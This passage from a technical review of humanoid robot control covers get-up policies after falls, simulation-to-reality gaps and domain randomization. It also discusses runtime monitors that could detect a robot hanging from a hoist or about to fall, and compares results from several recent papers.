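| HoST | Xu and colleagues | flat mat / slippery plastic | 1 of 10 / 0 of 10 |
| HumanUP, from the back | He and colleagues | six surfaces, including wet grass and snow | 78.3% |
| Unitree's built-in program | He and colleagues | the same six surfaces | 41.7% |
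| Unitree's built-in program | Xu and colleagues | flat mat / slippery plastic | 10 of 10 / 7 of 10 |
| FIRM | Xu and colleagues | flat mat / slippery plastic | 10 of 10 / 8 of 10 |

The two results for HoST are hard to reconcile. Xu and colleagues ran its published code, and in their simulator the robot stood up on flat ground in 99 percent of attempts, slightly more often than with FIRM. On their physical robot, the legs often crossed, and when the robot got upright it soon collapsed. They were testing a competitor to their own system and may have spent less time adjusting it to their robot. Huang and colleagues found that joint speeds on the physical robot differed noticeably from those in simulation. A policy this sensitive to the robot or the laboratory could succeed in one place and fail repeatedly in another, and each failed attempt adds limb movement close to the floor.

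How well a robot gets up also depends on its starting position. HoST needed tighter limits on the hips to prevent violent motion when training started with the robot on its front, and combining front and back starts in one policy made it worse. Unitree's program works only when the robot starts on its back. HumanUP first rolls the robot over with a separate policy, which succeeded in 98.3 percent of real-world attempts.

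Huang and colleagues also did not connect HoST to a walking controller, so another program or a person has to recognise the fall and switch to HoST. Until then, the walking policy may keep running while the robot is on the floor.

### A person within reach

People are often close to a fallen robot because they have come to pick it up. He et al. cite the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition for rescue robots, where robots fell in 26 of 46 trials and needed human help after 25 of those falls.

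None of the three get-up papers describes training with a simulated person near the robot. Their simulators contain floors, slopes, platforms and walls. The rewards cover height, posture, smoothness, motor strain and, for FIRM, damage to the robot. All three policies work from proprioception, so they cannot detect a bystander before contact. Three papers are a small sample, and a company may train differently without publishing it.

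The closest thing to protection for a bystander is a penalty in HoST for pushing a foot sideways against something with much more force than the foot presses down. The penalty has a weight of −25 on the platform, wall and slope, but zero on flat ground, where a robot in front of a crowd is most likely to fall.

Huang and colleagues report that their robot sometimes failed outdoors because it hit its surroundings while rising from a seat, and they suggest adding sensors to perceive the environment. A researcher could also put an obstacle the size of a crouching person beside the simulated robot and penalise every contact with it. But without cameras or touch sensors, a policy trained this way could only make all its movements smaller, or ease off after it had hit someone.

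## Simulation error and the limits of domain randomization

HoST, one of the get-up policies, did far worse on Xu and colleagues' physical robot than in their simulator. Engineers usually try to reduce this sim-to-real gap with domain randomization, which means varying parts of the simulator during training. Whether this can help a robot on a hoist depends on which parts they vary.

### Where a simulator goes wrong

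Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two things that the phrase "sim-to-real gap" often runs together. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated world and the physical one. The performance gap is what that difference costs one particular policy:

performance gap = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

Here J(π) is the total reward that policy π collects on average, with later rewards counting for less. A policy that tolerates errors can have a small performance gap even if it trained in a crude simulator. The survey also warns that a policy can have a large gap if it scores well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's mistakes.

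The main sources of the gap are well known:

| Source | Typical simulator | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Motor response | the commanded torque appears at once | torque lags, gears have play, electronics cap the current |
| Joint friction | none, or a smooth drag | a resting joint sticks until the torque passes a threshold |
| Delay | none | sensing, computing and communication take time |
| Mass | fixed values from a design file | values are hard to measure and can change over time |
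| Contact | rigid bodies that touch at points | materials deform, and feet stick, slip and lift |
| Battery | constant voltage | voltage sags under load and lowers the available torque |

The same error can matter a lot in one movement and hardly at all in another. *Humanoid SRL* (2026), which describes a humanoid with extra limbs, trains its policies with delays of up to 20 milliseconds between a command and its effect. In the one-joint model used earlier for a hanging robot, a 20-millisecond delay makes each correction less than a hundredth of a cycle late for a planted leg, which swings 0.4 times a second, but a twelfth of a cycle late for a free limb, which swings 4.1 times a second.

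Aljalbout and colleagues define the size of the reality gap as the average difference between where the simulator would move the robot next and where the robot really goes, taken over the states and actions that occur in the real world. If an engineer has checked a simulator only against a walking robot, the simulator's error is therefore known for walking and unknown for everything else.

*Physical AI* (2026), an overview of the field, recommends testing directly for errors in the simulator's physics by sending identical commands to the simulator and the robot and comparing how they respond. It adds that any gap grows once the controller reacts to the robot's own movements, because each response affects the next command.

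### A robot that could only walk backwards

Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, traced a failure of this kind to one missing parameter. They trained a policy for Lenovo's Saturn Lite, a 32-kilogram robot with six legs, using conventional randomization of the joint motors' inertia, smooth friction and gains. In Webots, a simulator they had not trained in, the policy did better than every alternative they tried. On the physical robot, it could walk backwards but fell when it walked forwards.

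The team then drove a lower-leg motor back and forth along a sine wave and found the values of inertia, smooth friction and static friction that best fit its motion. Static friction, the resistance a motor must overcome before a joint moves, was 0.44 newton-metres, about nine times the 0.048 they measured on a Unitree Go1. Saturn Lite is waterproof, and removing the sealing rings cut the static friction by 70 percent.

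Even 0.44 newton-metres is only 1 percent of the motor's maximum torque, which seems very little to make a six-legged robot fall. The researchers measured the motors without load, though, and friction under the robot's weight may well be higher. Their main evidence for the diagnosis is that a new policy, trained with static friction added to the randomization, walked steadily on flat ground and climbed stairs.

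They also tried replacing the simulated motors with a network trained on recordings of the real ones. They only had recordings of the robot walking backwards on a flat floor, because it couldn't yet do anything else. A policy trained with this network could walk forwards on flat ground, though unsteadily, and could not climb stairs.

Of the three policies, the one that fell on the physical robot performed best in Webots, and the one that climbed real stairs jittered and hopped there. Many laboratories test a policy in a second simulator as a safety check before running it on hardware, and this case shows that the check can miss an error both simulators share. Hu and colleagues don't report success rates over repeated trials, and they tested the full method on only one robot, so the study doesn't show how often static friction matters.

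### Training in many simulators at once

Hu and colleagues credit domain randomization to a 2017 paper by Tobin and colleagues, who trained a network to find objects in real photographs using computer-generated pictures with random colours, lighting and camera positions. Peng and colleagues applied the idea to physics the same year, varying masses, friction and controller gains in the simulation of a robot arm pushing a puck across a table.

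The method changes what the training algorithm maximizes. Let ξ be a list of simulator parameters, such as floor friction, trunk mass and motor strength, and let p be the distribution from which the program draws them. The goal is then

π* = argmax over π of E_{ξ ~ p} [ J_ξ(π) ]

where J_ξ(π) is the average total reward of policy π in a simulator with parameters ξ, and E is the average over the possible values of ξ. In practice, each of the thousands of simulated robots draws its own ξ, often at the start of a run, and keeps it until the run ends. The policy that comes out is the one that does best on average across all these slightly different worlds. If the physical robot behaves like one of them, the policy should work on it.

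Engineers choose p by hand, usually as a range around a best estimate. Here are the main ranges in five recent papers:

| Work | Robot | Ground friction | Mass | Motors | Delay | Pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canh and colleagues | Unitree G1 | 0.5 to 1.25 | base ±15% | strength ±10% | – | up to 50 N |
| Han and colleagues | ZERITH Z1 | 0.2 to 1.5 | payload ±5 kg, links ±20% | PD gains ±10% | – | – |
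| Zhang and colleagues | G1 and Booster T1 | 0.5 to 1.25 | base −1 to +3 kg, links −10% to +20% | PD gains ±10% | 0 to 20 ms | 1 m/s every 5 s |
| Cha and colleagues | TOCABI | ±40% of default | links ±40% | motor constant ±20% | 0 to 10 ms | up to 0.5 m/s |
| Hu and colleagues | Saturn Lite | 0.2 to 2 times default | payload −2 to +3 kg | strength ±20%, stiffness ±5% | – | 1 m/s every 8 s |

A dash means that the paper's list has no such item. The third row comes from *FALCON* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for humanoids that carry, pull and open things. The fourth comes from *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026), which uses a humanoid that is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 100 kilograms. Its row gives the randomization that the paper uses as a baseline for its own method.

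A wide range in such a table isn't evidence that the policy can handle it on hardware. Han and colleagues use the widest of the three absolute friction ranges, but they measured all their results in simulation and list real-world deployment as a limitation. Randomizing more parameters isn't necessarily better either. Hu and colleagues point out that a joint's smooth friction and the damping gain of its PD controller have the same effect on its motion, so randomizing both adds nothing over randomizing one.

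### Why the usual ranges do not reach the hoist

The friction, mass and motor strength in the table vary, but the robot is always on the ground and never attached to a rope. If a policy is reliable only close to the conditions it trained in, widening these ranges won't prepare it for hanging.

Cha and colleagues' analysis makes it possible to check this more exactly. They show that every change to a simulator's parameters has the same effect as leaving the parameters alone and adding an extra torque:

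inertia + velocity effects + gravity + contact = motor torque + τ_DR(s; ξ)

The left side contains the standard terms of the robot's equation of motion. On the right, τ_DR is the extra torque, which depends on the robot's state s and the parameters ξ. The equation also covers forces on the trunk, because the simulator treats the trunk as if imaginary joints connected it to the world. They argue that randomization works only if some choice of ξ makes τ_DR match the difference between the simulator and the physical robot.

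On a hoist that difference is large, because the rope carries the G1's whole weight of about 340 newtons and the floor no longer pushes on the feet. None of the parameters that Canh and colleagues vary has nearly as large an effect. Lower friction reduces the floor's sideways grip but not its support, and weaker motors don't change the load on the feet. Taking 15 percent off the mass reduces that load by 51 newtons, if the reduction applies to the whole robot and not just the base. A 50-newton push would remove another 50 if it pointed straight up. With both reductions, the standing robot's feet still carry 70 percent of their usual load, and they would carry 41 percent if both ranges were doubled.

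Lowering the mass to zero would unload the feet completely, but it would also remove the robot's inertia, which a hanging robot keeps.

Simulator error doesn't appear to be necessary for the thrashing. In Dong and colleagues' simulated suspension tests, the controllers without rope training were several times as jerky as HAFO, and a better model of the motors or the floor would not have prevented that jerkiness.

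*Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) adjusts the robot to match the simulator, adding a fast control layer that makes each physical motor behave like the simulator's ideal motor. This should help with friction, play in the gears and delay. But the same limitation applies, because a hanging robot with perfect motors would carry out the policy's unsuitable commands more accurately.

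### Policies that work far outside their ranges

Some policies work far outside their training conditions, which weakens this argument's claim that policies are reliable only near them. Rudin, Kolvenbach and colleagues (2021), in *Cat-like Jumping and Landing of Legged Robots in Low-gravity*, trained SpaceBok, a 22-kilogram four-legged robot, to turn its body in flight on an asteroid or inside a spacecraft. With nothing to push against, it swings its legs one way to turn its trunk the other. Each foot carried an added weight, which training varied between 230 and 430 grams. In simulation, the finished policy still turned the robot with weights from 30 to 730 grams, and at 30 and 730 grams it did almost as well as policies trained for those weights.

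A likely reason is that lighter feet make each swing turn the body less, but still in the right direction. The policy receives the remaining angle and keeps swinging until that angle reaches zero, so a robot with light feet takes longer to finish the turn.

When a humanoid hangs from a hoist, moving its legs doesn't correct its lean. Repeating the correction, which helps SpaceBok, only adds leg motion here.

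Physical tests of SpaceBok also suggest that simulators are weakest at modeling contact. When the robot was mounted on a bearing that let its body turn freely, its turns closely matched the simulated ones. It could also recover from pushes by hand, although its training had included none. It then jumped between two walls while floating on an almost frictionless platform. The error in its jump speed was below 8 percent in simulation but reached 25 percent on hardware, probably because the simulator had the friction between feet and walls wrong. The simulation was most accurate when the feet touched nothing, which suggests that a hanging humanoid would be easier to simulate accurately than a walking one.

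Cha and colleagues tested their randomized baseline within and beyond its training ranges. It completed 94.1 percent of 2,048 simulated walks in the conditions it had trained in, and 89.5 percent when they made every range 10 percent wider. Failures rose from 120 to 216, so performance got worse but did not collapse. They also added variation in floor friction, which they described as far outside the training range, but their parameter table shows that the baseline had trained on a wider friction range. The extra failures therefore probably came from the other parameters.

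The baseline did much worse when the researchers changed something that no parameter represented:

- They added a spring to every joint in the simulator. Of three policies trained with different random seeds, two fell and the third stayed in place.
- They made the simulated floor soft and uneven and changed the robot's feet. All three policies fell within six seconds.
- They laid a gym mat 6 centimetres thick in front of the physical robot. Every version of the baseline fell on it, although these policies had walked on the laboratory's uneven, slippery floor.

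The baseline was not strong. Even in the standard simulation, with no added springs, it averaged 0.42 metres a second when told to walk at 0.8. A better-tuned version might have crossed the mat, though a mat is a much smaller change than a missing floor.

Their own method did cross the mat, though its training included no soft floors. They gave half of the simulated robots a small neural network with random weights, redrawn for each run, that added torques depending on the robot's state. This replaced the variation of masses and friction. The torques had no physical meaning, but some apparently resembled the effect of a soft floor. The policy succeeded in 99.7 percent of simulated walks within the baseline's ranges and 98.4 percent in the widened ones.

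So whether training covered the mat depends on how one describes it, since the mat was not among the floor types the policy practised on, but its forces may have been within the range used in training. By the same reasoning, a policy could survive a hoist if its random training forces were large enough, but Cha and colleagues limit the force on the trunk to 80 newtons, about 8 percent of TOCABI's weight. They also assume that the simulator is nearly correct when the robot is off the ground, still and in its default pose, so they designed the random network to add nothing then. This is reasonable for errors in the physics, since SpaceBok's simulation was also most accurate without contact, but it means that hanging still in the default pose would be among the conditions the method disturbs least.

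### Forces that lift the robot

Random forces can change how hard the feet press on the ground, which weakens the claim that no widening of the randomization ranges would cover a robot on a hoist. FALCON trained its policies with forces that pulled on both hands in any direction. In one version of the training, the upward part could reach 50 newtons on each hand. That much on both hands at once would reduce the load on a G1's feet by about 30 percent. The policy receives no measurement of the force and has to infer it from the last five steps of its own readings and outputs.

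This force training helped with the forces it covered. Under medium forces, it reduced the error in following the commanded speed from 0.66 to 0.30. The physical G1 and T1 robots pulled carts that needed up to 100 newtons and opened doors that needed up to 40.

Raising the upward limit from 100 newtons to 340 would lift the G1 off the floor. Somewhere between those limits, the wider range becomes a new situation, though it is hard to say exactly where. The reward changes once the robot leaves the floor, because it can no longer walk at the commanded speed. It then loses the main part of its reward whatever its legs do, and the algorithm has little to learn from except the penalties. This is presumably why Dong and colleagues, whose virtual rope does lift the robot, reward it for something else while it hangs.

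### What wider ranges cost

The formula above shows one reason engineers don't widen every range and add every force they can think of. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 percent of the simulated floors are almost as slippery as ice. A brisk policy scores 100 on ordinary floors and nothing on icy ones, while a cautious policy scores 90 everywhere. The brisk policy averages 95, so training favors it. If a wider range makes 20 percent of the floors icy, the brisk policy averages only 80 and training favors the cautious one. The robot will then walk cautiously even on ordinary floors. *FADA* (2026), a method for adapting humanoid controllers to the physical robot, notes that broad randomization often produces this kind of overly conservative policy.

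Too much variation can also stop a policy from learning. When Hu and colleagues added the measured static friction directly to the simulator, their robot learned to stand still. They suggest that an untrained policy's random commands were too weak and erratic to overcome the friction, so the robot never moved enough to discover that walking earned a reward. Starting with a policy that could already walk and adding the friction all at once also failed. When they added it in small steps, the physical robot shook so badly that it could hardly stand.

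Widening the range worked. The static friction of the joints was drawn from anywhere between zero and 1.2 times the measured value. Some simulated robots then had almost no static friction, which made walking easy to learn, and the policy could carry that skill over to the harder cases. The wider range made training easier here because the values it added were easier to learn from.

Rudin and colleagues also trained some SpaceBok policies that did not move. If the robot started at a large angle from its target, these policies stayed still and incurred the penalty for facing the wrong way, because swinging the legs risked making them collide, which carried a much larger penalty. The researchers fixed this by starting with small angles and increasing them as the policy improved, an approach called a curriculum.

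A curriculum can stall if its hardest tasks are impossible. FALCON raises the forces on the robot's hands as the policy improves, but it first calculates the largest force the arm can hold. For each joint, it divides the torque left after holding up the arm by the force's moment arm about that joint, and the smallest result sets the limit. For example, a joint that has 25 newton-metres available and uses 5 to hold up the arm can resist a force of 50 newtons with a moment arm of 0.4 metres.

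When Zhang and colleagues drew forces without this limit, the training program never got beyond 60 percent of the planned strength. Practicing against impossible forces also made the policy worse at everything else. Even with no force on the hands, its arm posture error was 0.42, compared with 0.23 for the policy trained with the limit.

For the hoist, this suggests introducing the rope's pull gradually and keeping some of the simulated robots on the floor. Cha and colleagues similarly leave half of their robots undisturbed so that the policy learns a proper gait. A designer could measure how much training with hanging robots worsens walking by training the same policy with different shares of them and comparing the results.

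### Working out which world the robot is in

A policy doesn't have to use the same behaviour in every simulator if it can tell them apart. Saturn Lite's policy uses a method called Rapid Motor Adaptation, or RMA, which trains in two stages. In the first, a teacher policy receives the true values of the random parameters, including the robot's mass, the floor's friction and the static friction of its joints. A small network compresses these into a short list of numbers, z. The physical robot cannot measure the parameters, so in the second stage another network learns to produce the same z from the last ten steps of joint readings, tilt and commands. If a joint moves less than its command should have moved it, for example, the friction is probably high. The second network learns by minimizing

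(z from the true parameters − z from recent readings)²

and a student policy learns to copy the teacher using only this estimate. Only the student and its networks run on the robot. Hu and colleagues credit RMA with letting their policy cope with different amounts of friction.

An adaptation module of this kind could in principle respond to hanging, but z can only describe the parameters that training varied. Nothing in Saturn Lite's list represents a missing floor, so when the robot hangs from a hoist, the module would still have to produce some combination of mass and friction. Nobody has checked which combination it would produce. The robot might then walk as if it were very light or standing on ice.

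Saturn Lite also has a separate network that estimates the trunk's speed and whether each foot is touching the ground, and passes these estimates to the policy. A humanoid with such an estimator might correctly detect that both feet are in the air, but it still wouldn't have learned how to respond.

After a policy has been trained in simulation, FADA uses a small amount of data from the physical robot to adjust the part of the controller that carries out movements, without rebuilding the simulator. For a hanging robot, this would require letting it hang and thrash long enough to collect the data.

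### How a situation gets into the training

A policy handles a rope much better after practising with one, so the choice of what to include in training matters. Engineers sometimes add whatever went wrong last time. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for teaching humanoids from recordings of human movement, includes random joint friction because the ankle linkage of Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot tends to stick. After running the finished policy on a physical G1, the team found that the robot's ankles were too stiff, so they added rough terrain to the second half of training. This let the policy first learn the style of the movements on a flat floor.

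Hu and colleagues worked the same way. They added static friction to training after the robot fell and they looked for the cause. This is sensible engineering, but it is more likely to fix failures that happen often, in the laboratory that trains the policy, to people who can change the training. A laboratory that always lowers the robot before starting the policy, as the manufacturers' manuals advise, would never see it thrash on the hoist. If a customer starts the policy before lowering the robot, the manufacturer may receive only a video of the failure.

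The other features that researchers simulate depend on the task. *SwingBot* is about swinging from a bar, so it varies static friction between 0.4 and 2.2 for the hook or stick that the robot grips. Dong and colleagues added a rope because they wanted a robot that could work while suspended. An ordinary walking robot may spend time on a hoist every day during start-up, but the hoist isn't part of its task, so it's easy to leave out of the simulator.

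Cha and colleagues note that some simulators don't let a program change how soft the contacts are once training has begun. This limit doesn't prevent adding a hoist, as HAFO's virtual rope shows.

Someone still has to anticipate each situation and decide what the robot should do in it. A policy trained with the robot hanging by its shoulders, both feet in the air, may still fail when two people hold the robot up by its arms. It may also fail when a taut line pulls on the robot's head while its feet are on the floor, as may have happened in the May 2025 clip.

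## Detecting that the robot has left familiar conditions

Engineers cannot train a policy on every way that a rope, a wall or a person might hold a robot. They can run a second program, called a runtime monitor, alongside the policy to signal trouble and, if needed, hand control to something else. Some monitors flag sensor readings unlike those in training, others predict that the robot can no longer avoid a fall, and a few flag erratic commands. A robot hanging still and upright gives almost the same readings as a standing one, so most of these monitors would probably let its policy start, though a much cruder check would prevent that.

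### Checking the load on the feet

A start-up program could block a walking policy from running until the feet carry most of the robot's weight. This check would fit into the usual start-up routine after the feet touch the ground, while the PD controller still holds the joints at fixed angles.

Foot sensors are not always available. *PACE* (2026), which describes a controller for four-legged robots, notes that most such robots either have no foot-force sensors or have sensors too noisy to use directly. Its designers calculate the force from the motors instead. Their program takes the measured motion of the body and joints and works out the torque each joint would need if nothing touched the foot. Any difference from the measured torque is attributed to the ground:

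torque expected without contact − measured torque = Jᵀ × foot force

J is the leg's Jacobian, a matrix that relates joint speeds to foot speed, and its transpose Jᵀ converts a force at the foot into joint torques. The program then corrects physically impossible answers, such as the floor pulling the foot down.

On a humanoid with bent knees, a loaded knee settles much farther from its target angle than a free one. Each leg of a standing G1 carries about 170 newtons. If the knee is 10 centimetres in front of the line along which the ground pushes, its motor must supply 17 newton-metres. When the leg is in the air, the motor holds up only the shank and foot. That takes about 1 newton-metre if they weigh 2 kilograms and their centre of mass is 5 centimetres off the vertical through the knee. With a stiffness of 150 newton-metres per radian, the loaded knee settles 0.11 radian from its target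 and the free knee less than 0.01, so a program could estimate the load from joint angles alone. This fails when the leg is nearly straight. With the knee only 1 centimetre in front of the line, a fully loaded leg needs just 1.7 newton-metres, which joint friction could hide.

*TACOS* (2026), a paper on choosing footholds, warns that force estimates from motor torque are sensitive to friction, play in the gears and errors in the robot model. Grinberg and Ding (2025), in *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor*, avoid the friction problem with a low-cost torque sensor that fits on every joint. It agreed with reference measurements to within about 4 percent on average, but they tested it on a two-joint arm, not a walking robot. For humanoids, *QuietWalk* (2026) estimates ground forces with a neural network constrained by the equations of motion, and *PRIME* (2026)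 reconstructs the forces under the G1's feet. *PRIME* checks its method against a simulator because it had no measured foot forces from the physical robot.

A start-up check can tolerate these errors because it only has to distinguish about 340 newtons from almost nothing. With the knees bent as above, an error of 2 newton-metres at each knee shifts the total force by 40 newtons. If the program required the feet to carry at least 80 percent of the robot's weight, it would also refuse to start a robot whose feet touch the floor while a taut rope carries half the load, but it would not detect a rope pulling sideways on the head.

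The manuals for the G1 and the AgiBot X2 leave this check to the person with the remote control, and it is unclear whether either robot also performs it automatically. If Liv's account of the REK accident is right, the software his team ran on the H1 did not enforce such a check. A check built into a manufacturer's own start-up program might not apply when customers load their own policies.

Somebody can also hoist a robot after its policy has started. A walking humanoid nearly always has a foot on the ground, so a program could stop the policy whenever both feet bear no weight for 0.3 seconds. In the one-joint model, an unstable limb reaches high speed in 60 milliseconds, so this rule would shorten the thrashing but not prevent the first kick.

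### Flagging unfamiliar readings

Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026), in *RAPT*, built a monitor for the G1 that runs 50 times a second beside an existing policy. It is a neural network with a memory of earlier readings, trained only on simulated runs in which the policy behaved normally. At every step, it gives an expected value μ and a typical spread σ for each sensor reading, and the program scores each reading by how badly it fits:

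score = ½ × [ (reading − μ)² / σ² + log σ² ]

If a joint's speed normally varies by 0.5 radians a second and is 5 away from its expected value, the first term adds 50 to the score. The same error adds only 0.5 for a joint whose speed normally varies by 5. The alarm goes off if any score, or the average of all the scores, rises well above the highest value it reached in a short set of normal runs. Checking each reading separately worked better in simulation than checking only the average, because many faults affect just a few sensors or joints.

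On the physical G1, the researchers recorded 15 normal runs and 63 with a deliberate fault, such as a push, a collision, an extra load, a delay or a failed motor. The monitor, combined with a simple check that each reading is within its usual range, caught 56 of the 63 faults and raised one false alarm. Three older detectors caught between 16 and 18 faults each, with two to nine false alarms.

The faults included bad starting conditions and altered contact, but Munn and colleagues don't mention starting on a hoist. Their standard network checks whether the readings look normal, and a motionless hanging robot's readings mostly do. For walking, they used a version that predicts each set of readings from the previous readings and command, which has a much better chance of catching a hanging robot. In the one-joint model, the same torque accelerates a free shank about a hundred times as fast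 as a planted leg, so the prediction error could show up within 20 milliseconds of the first strong command, but not before it.

Other methods estimate how unfamiliar an input is without predicting the robot's motion. An engineer can train several networks on the same data and measure how much their outputs disagree, which tends to be more on unfamiliar inputs. Each network added to this ensemble requires more computing. Random network distillation needs only two networks. As Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) explain in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, one network has random weights that never change, and the other learns to reproduce its output on familiar data. The gap between the two outputs stays small on inputs like the training data and grows on others. Munn and colleagues point out that uncertainty methods can miss a change in the robot's surroundings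 when the policy remains "confidently wrong". A hanging start is a likely example, because the input contains little sign of the change.

### A fallback for unreliable vision

*PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows what a monitor can do when the policy has already practised the fallback. The robot, a four-legged Unitree Go2, jumps gaps and climbs platforms using a depth camera, which measures the distance to surfaces ahead. Glare, motion blur or a covered lens can make the camera's images useless.

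The researchers trained a teacher policy in simulation with an exact map of the terrain. On ordinary ground such as slopes and stairs, they hid the map in 40 percent of the runs, so the teacher also learned to walk from proprioception alone. They then trained a student policy to copy the teacher using depth images. The student's network estimates the terrain and how uncertain that estimate is. From these and proprioception, another small network computes a score between 0 and 1 for whether the images are usable. When the score falls below 0.5, the program replaces the visual input with zeros and the robot walks without vision. Vision returns only when the score reaches 0.8. The gap between the thresholds keeps the program from repeatedly switching vision on and off, which the researchers say could disturb the policy.

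In simulation with badly corrupted images, the student completed 95 to 100 percent of runs on each of five ordinary terrains. A student whose teacher had never practised without the map completed no runs. On the physical Go2, the researchers tested six kinds of visual corruption on flat ground and stairs at three speeds, with five attempts at each combination. The robot failed 7 of the 180 attempts, all on stairs, and five of those failures involved heavy motion blur.

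*PROOF*'s uncertainty estimate responds to bad images, not to lost contact. It rises while the robot is in the air over a gap only because the edge of the gap leaves the camera's view. A Go2 hanging from a rope with a clear view of the floor would probably keep using its camera and its normal walking behaviour. The training method could still be useful for a robot on a hoist. A designer could pair an estimate of foot load with a policy that has practised keeping its legs still, as HAFO has, so that the program switches to a behaviour that suits the situation.

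### Predicting a fall the robot cannot prevent

Early monitors for predicting falls used simple rules. *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) describes a Google project that trained a legged robot directly on hardware. Whenever the body dropped too low or tilted too far, the program handed control to a recovery policy, and it returned control only when an approximate model predicted that the robot would stay safe. The robot learned two gaits without falling, and fell only four times while learning to balance on two legs. A humanoid hanging upright just above the floor would pass both checks, because its tilt is zero and its trunk is slightly higher than usual.

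Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, replaced hand-set limits with a learned prediction for the G1. They started with a balancing policy that tries to bring the robot to a standstill, and trained a network to predict whether it will succeed. A function g measures how far the robot is from standing still. It combines the speed and rotation of the trunk, the speed of the fastest joint and the distance from normal standing height, and it is zero or negative once all of these are within set bounds. The value of a state x is

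V(x) = average, over possible futures, of the lowest g reached within 3 seconds

The futures differ because the simulator varies the sensor noise, floor friction, body mass and PD gains. A low V means the balancing policy will probably bring the robot to rest, and a V close to 1 means it will almost certainly fail.

Feng and colleagues trained the network on two kinds of target. For the kind that takes less computation, the program runs the balancing policy for a few steps and uses the network's own estimate for the rest of the 3 seconds. For the other, it runs the policy to the end 32 times and averages the results. A network trained only on the first kind raised too many alarms during normal walking.

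It was harder to obtain examples near the edge of what the robot can recover from. Placing a simulated robot in random poses may put its feet inside the floor, which makes the simulated physics go wrong. The researchers instead trained an "explorer" that adjusts the hip joints of a walking robot and pushes its trunk with up to 50 newtons. It is rewarded for reaching states where the prediction is uncertain while avoiding those already known to be unrecoverable. The balancing policy then runs from these states, and the results are added to the training data. After 30 rounds, which took about six hours, the monitor correctly recognised 89 percent of the recoverable states in a separate test with hard pushes, up from 67 percent at the start.

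Random network distillation estimates the uncertainty σ. The program switches to the balancing policy when V rises above −0.2 or σ rises above 0.2, and the balancing policy stays in control until the robot stands still. The program therefore treats states too unfamiliar for the monitor to judge as unrecoverable.

The main tests used simulated walking, in which the program pushed the pelvis, trunk or a foot with forces of up to 250 newtons. The researchers ran a healthy walking policy and a degraded one, which received very noisy readings and sometimes none at all. There were 4,096 trials for each combination of policy and maximum push length:

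| Longest push | Healthy: falls without monitor | Healthy: falls with monitor | Healthy: trials with a switch | Degraded: falls without monitor | Degraded: falls with monitor | Degraded: trials with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35.0% | 10.6% | 93.3% |
| 0.1 s | 0.6% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 37.7% | 11.7% | 93.8% |
| 0.2 s | 5.9% | 4.6% | 13.0% | 43.6% | 16.0% | 94.1% |
| 0.3 s | 12.2% | 8.9% | 20.2% | 47.8% | 20.8% | 94.8% |

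The degraded walker benefited most, though largely because the balancing policy took over in nearly every trial. With the healthy walker and the longest pushes, the monitor flagged every fall in advance, but switching control prevented only about a quarter of them. Control switched in 20 percent of trials, but only 12 percent would have ended in a fall without the switch, so about 40 percent of the switches were unnecessary.

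In that hardest band, an average of 0.58 seconds (29 policy steps) passed between a confident prediction of failure (V of at least 0.9) and the trunk hitting the ground. By the time of that prediction, the balancing policy has almost no chance of preventing the fall, so the warning is useful mainly for limiting the damage. The results on the physical G1 are demonstrations without success rates, and the researchers describe their predictions as uncalibrated.

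Nobody has tested this monitor on a hoist, but its design suggests that it would not prevent the controller from starting while the robot hangs. A robot that hangs motionless meets most of the conditions for a successful recovery, since its trunk and joints are not moving. On the physical robot, a network estimates height from proprioception, and its estimate would probably be normal standing height. Once the legs began to thrash, the uncertainty might well trigger a switch to a balancing policy, but that policy was also trained on a floor and might thrash too.

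### Catching erratic commands

A monitor can also check whether the controller's commands make sense, without using the robot's state. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes STAC, a method for robots that handle objects. Their policies plan several movements ahead, so each new plan overlaps the previous one. If the overlapping parts keep conflicting, STAC reports erratic behaviour. An ordinary walking policy outputs only the next set of target angles, so there is no overlap to compare.

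An engineer could monitor how much a humanoid's policy changes its output from one control step to the next. Dong and colleagues measured this in their suspension tests, and the change was about twelve times as large in the version of HAFO trained without outside forces. A program that averaged this change over the last ten control steps would very likely have detected the thrashing of REK's robot, but only after a fifth of a second. The program might also trip when a robot takes fast steps to recover from a hard push, and stopping the policy then would make the robot fall.

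Römer and colleagues reduce such mistakes by predicting a failure only when, over a short period, the readings have been unfamiliar and the planned actions uncertain. They reason that a policy can often handle a new situation, and that even successful runs contain uncertain moments. A humanoid could combine foot load with jerky output in the same way. Thrashing on a hoist would meet both conditions, because the feet carry no weight and the output is jerky. A hard push also makes the output jerky, but at least one foot still carries weight, and a good jump unloads the feet without making the output jerky.

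### False alarms at 50 checks a second

A monitor that checks 50 times a second makes 180,000 checks an hour, so to average one false alarm an hour, it can be wrong on only about 6 checks in a million. Wang and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent of policy steps for the *PROOF* network with clear images, using a single threshold of 0.5. At that rate, the monitor would be wrong on 720 checks an hour.

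Engineers often require several alarms in a row before acting. This removes few false alarms when consecutive readings are nearly identical, because a monitor that is wrong now will probably still be wrong 20 milliseconds later. With a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent per check, independent errors would produce three false alarms in a row about once in 87 hours. If each false alarm instead has a 90 percent chance of continuing to the next check, the 720 false alarms in an hour form about 72 episodes, and about 58 of them last for three checks or more. Waiting for three alarms then removes only a fifth of the false switches and delays every real one by 40 milliseconds.

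Published tests are too short to establish false-alarm rates this low. Munn and colleagues had one false alarm, during a 10-minute run. None of their 15 normal runs was longer, so together the runs cover at most two and a half hours. Feng and colleagues' monitor raised no false alarms in 4,096 undisturbed trials, but its true rate could still be as high as about 0.07 percent per trial, or about one false alarm every four hours if each trial lasted 10 seconds.

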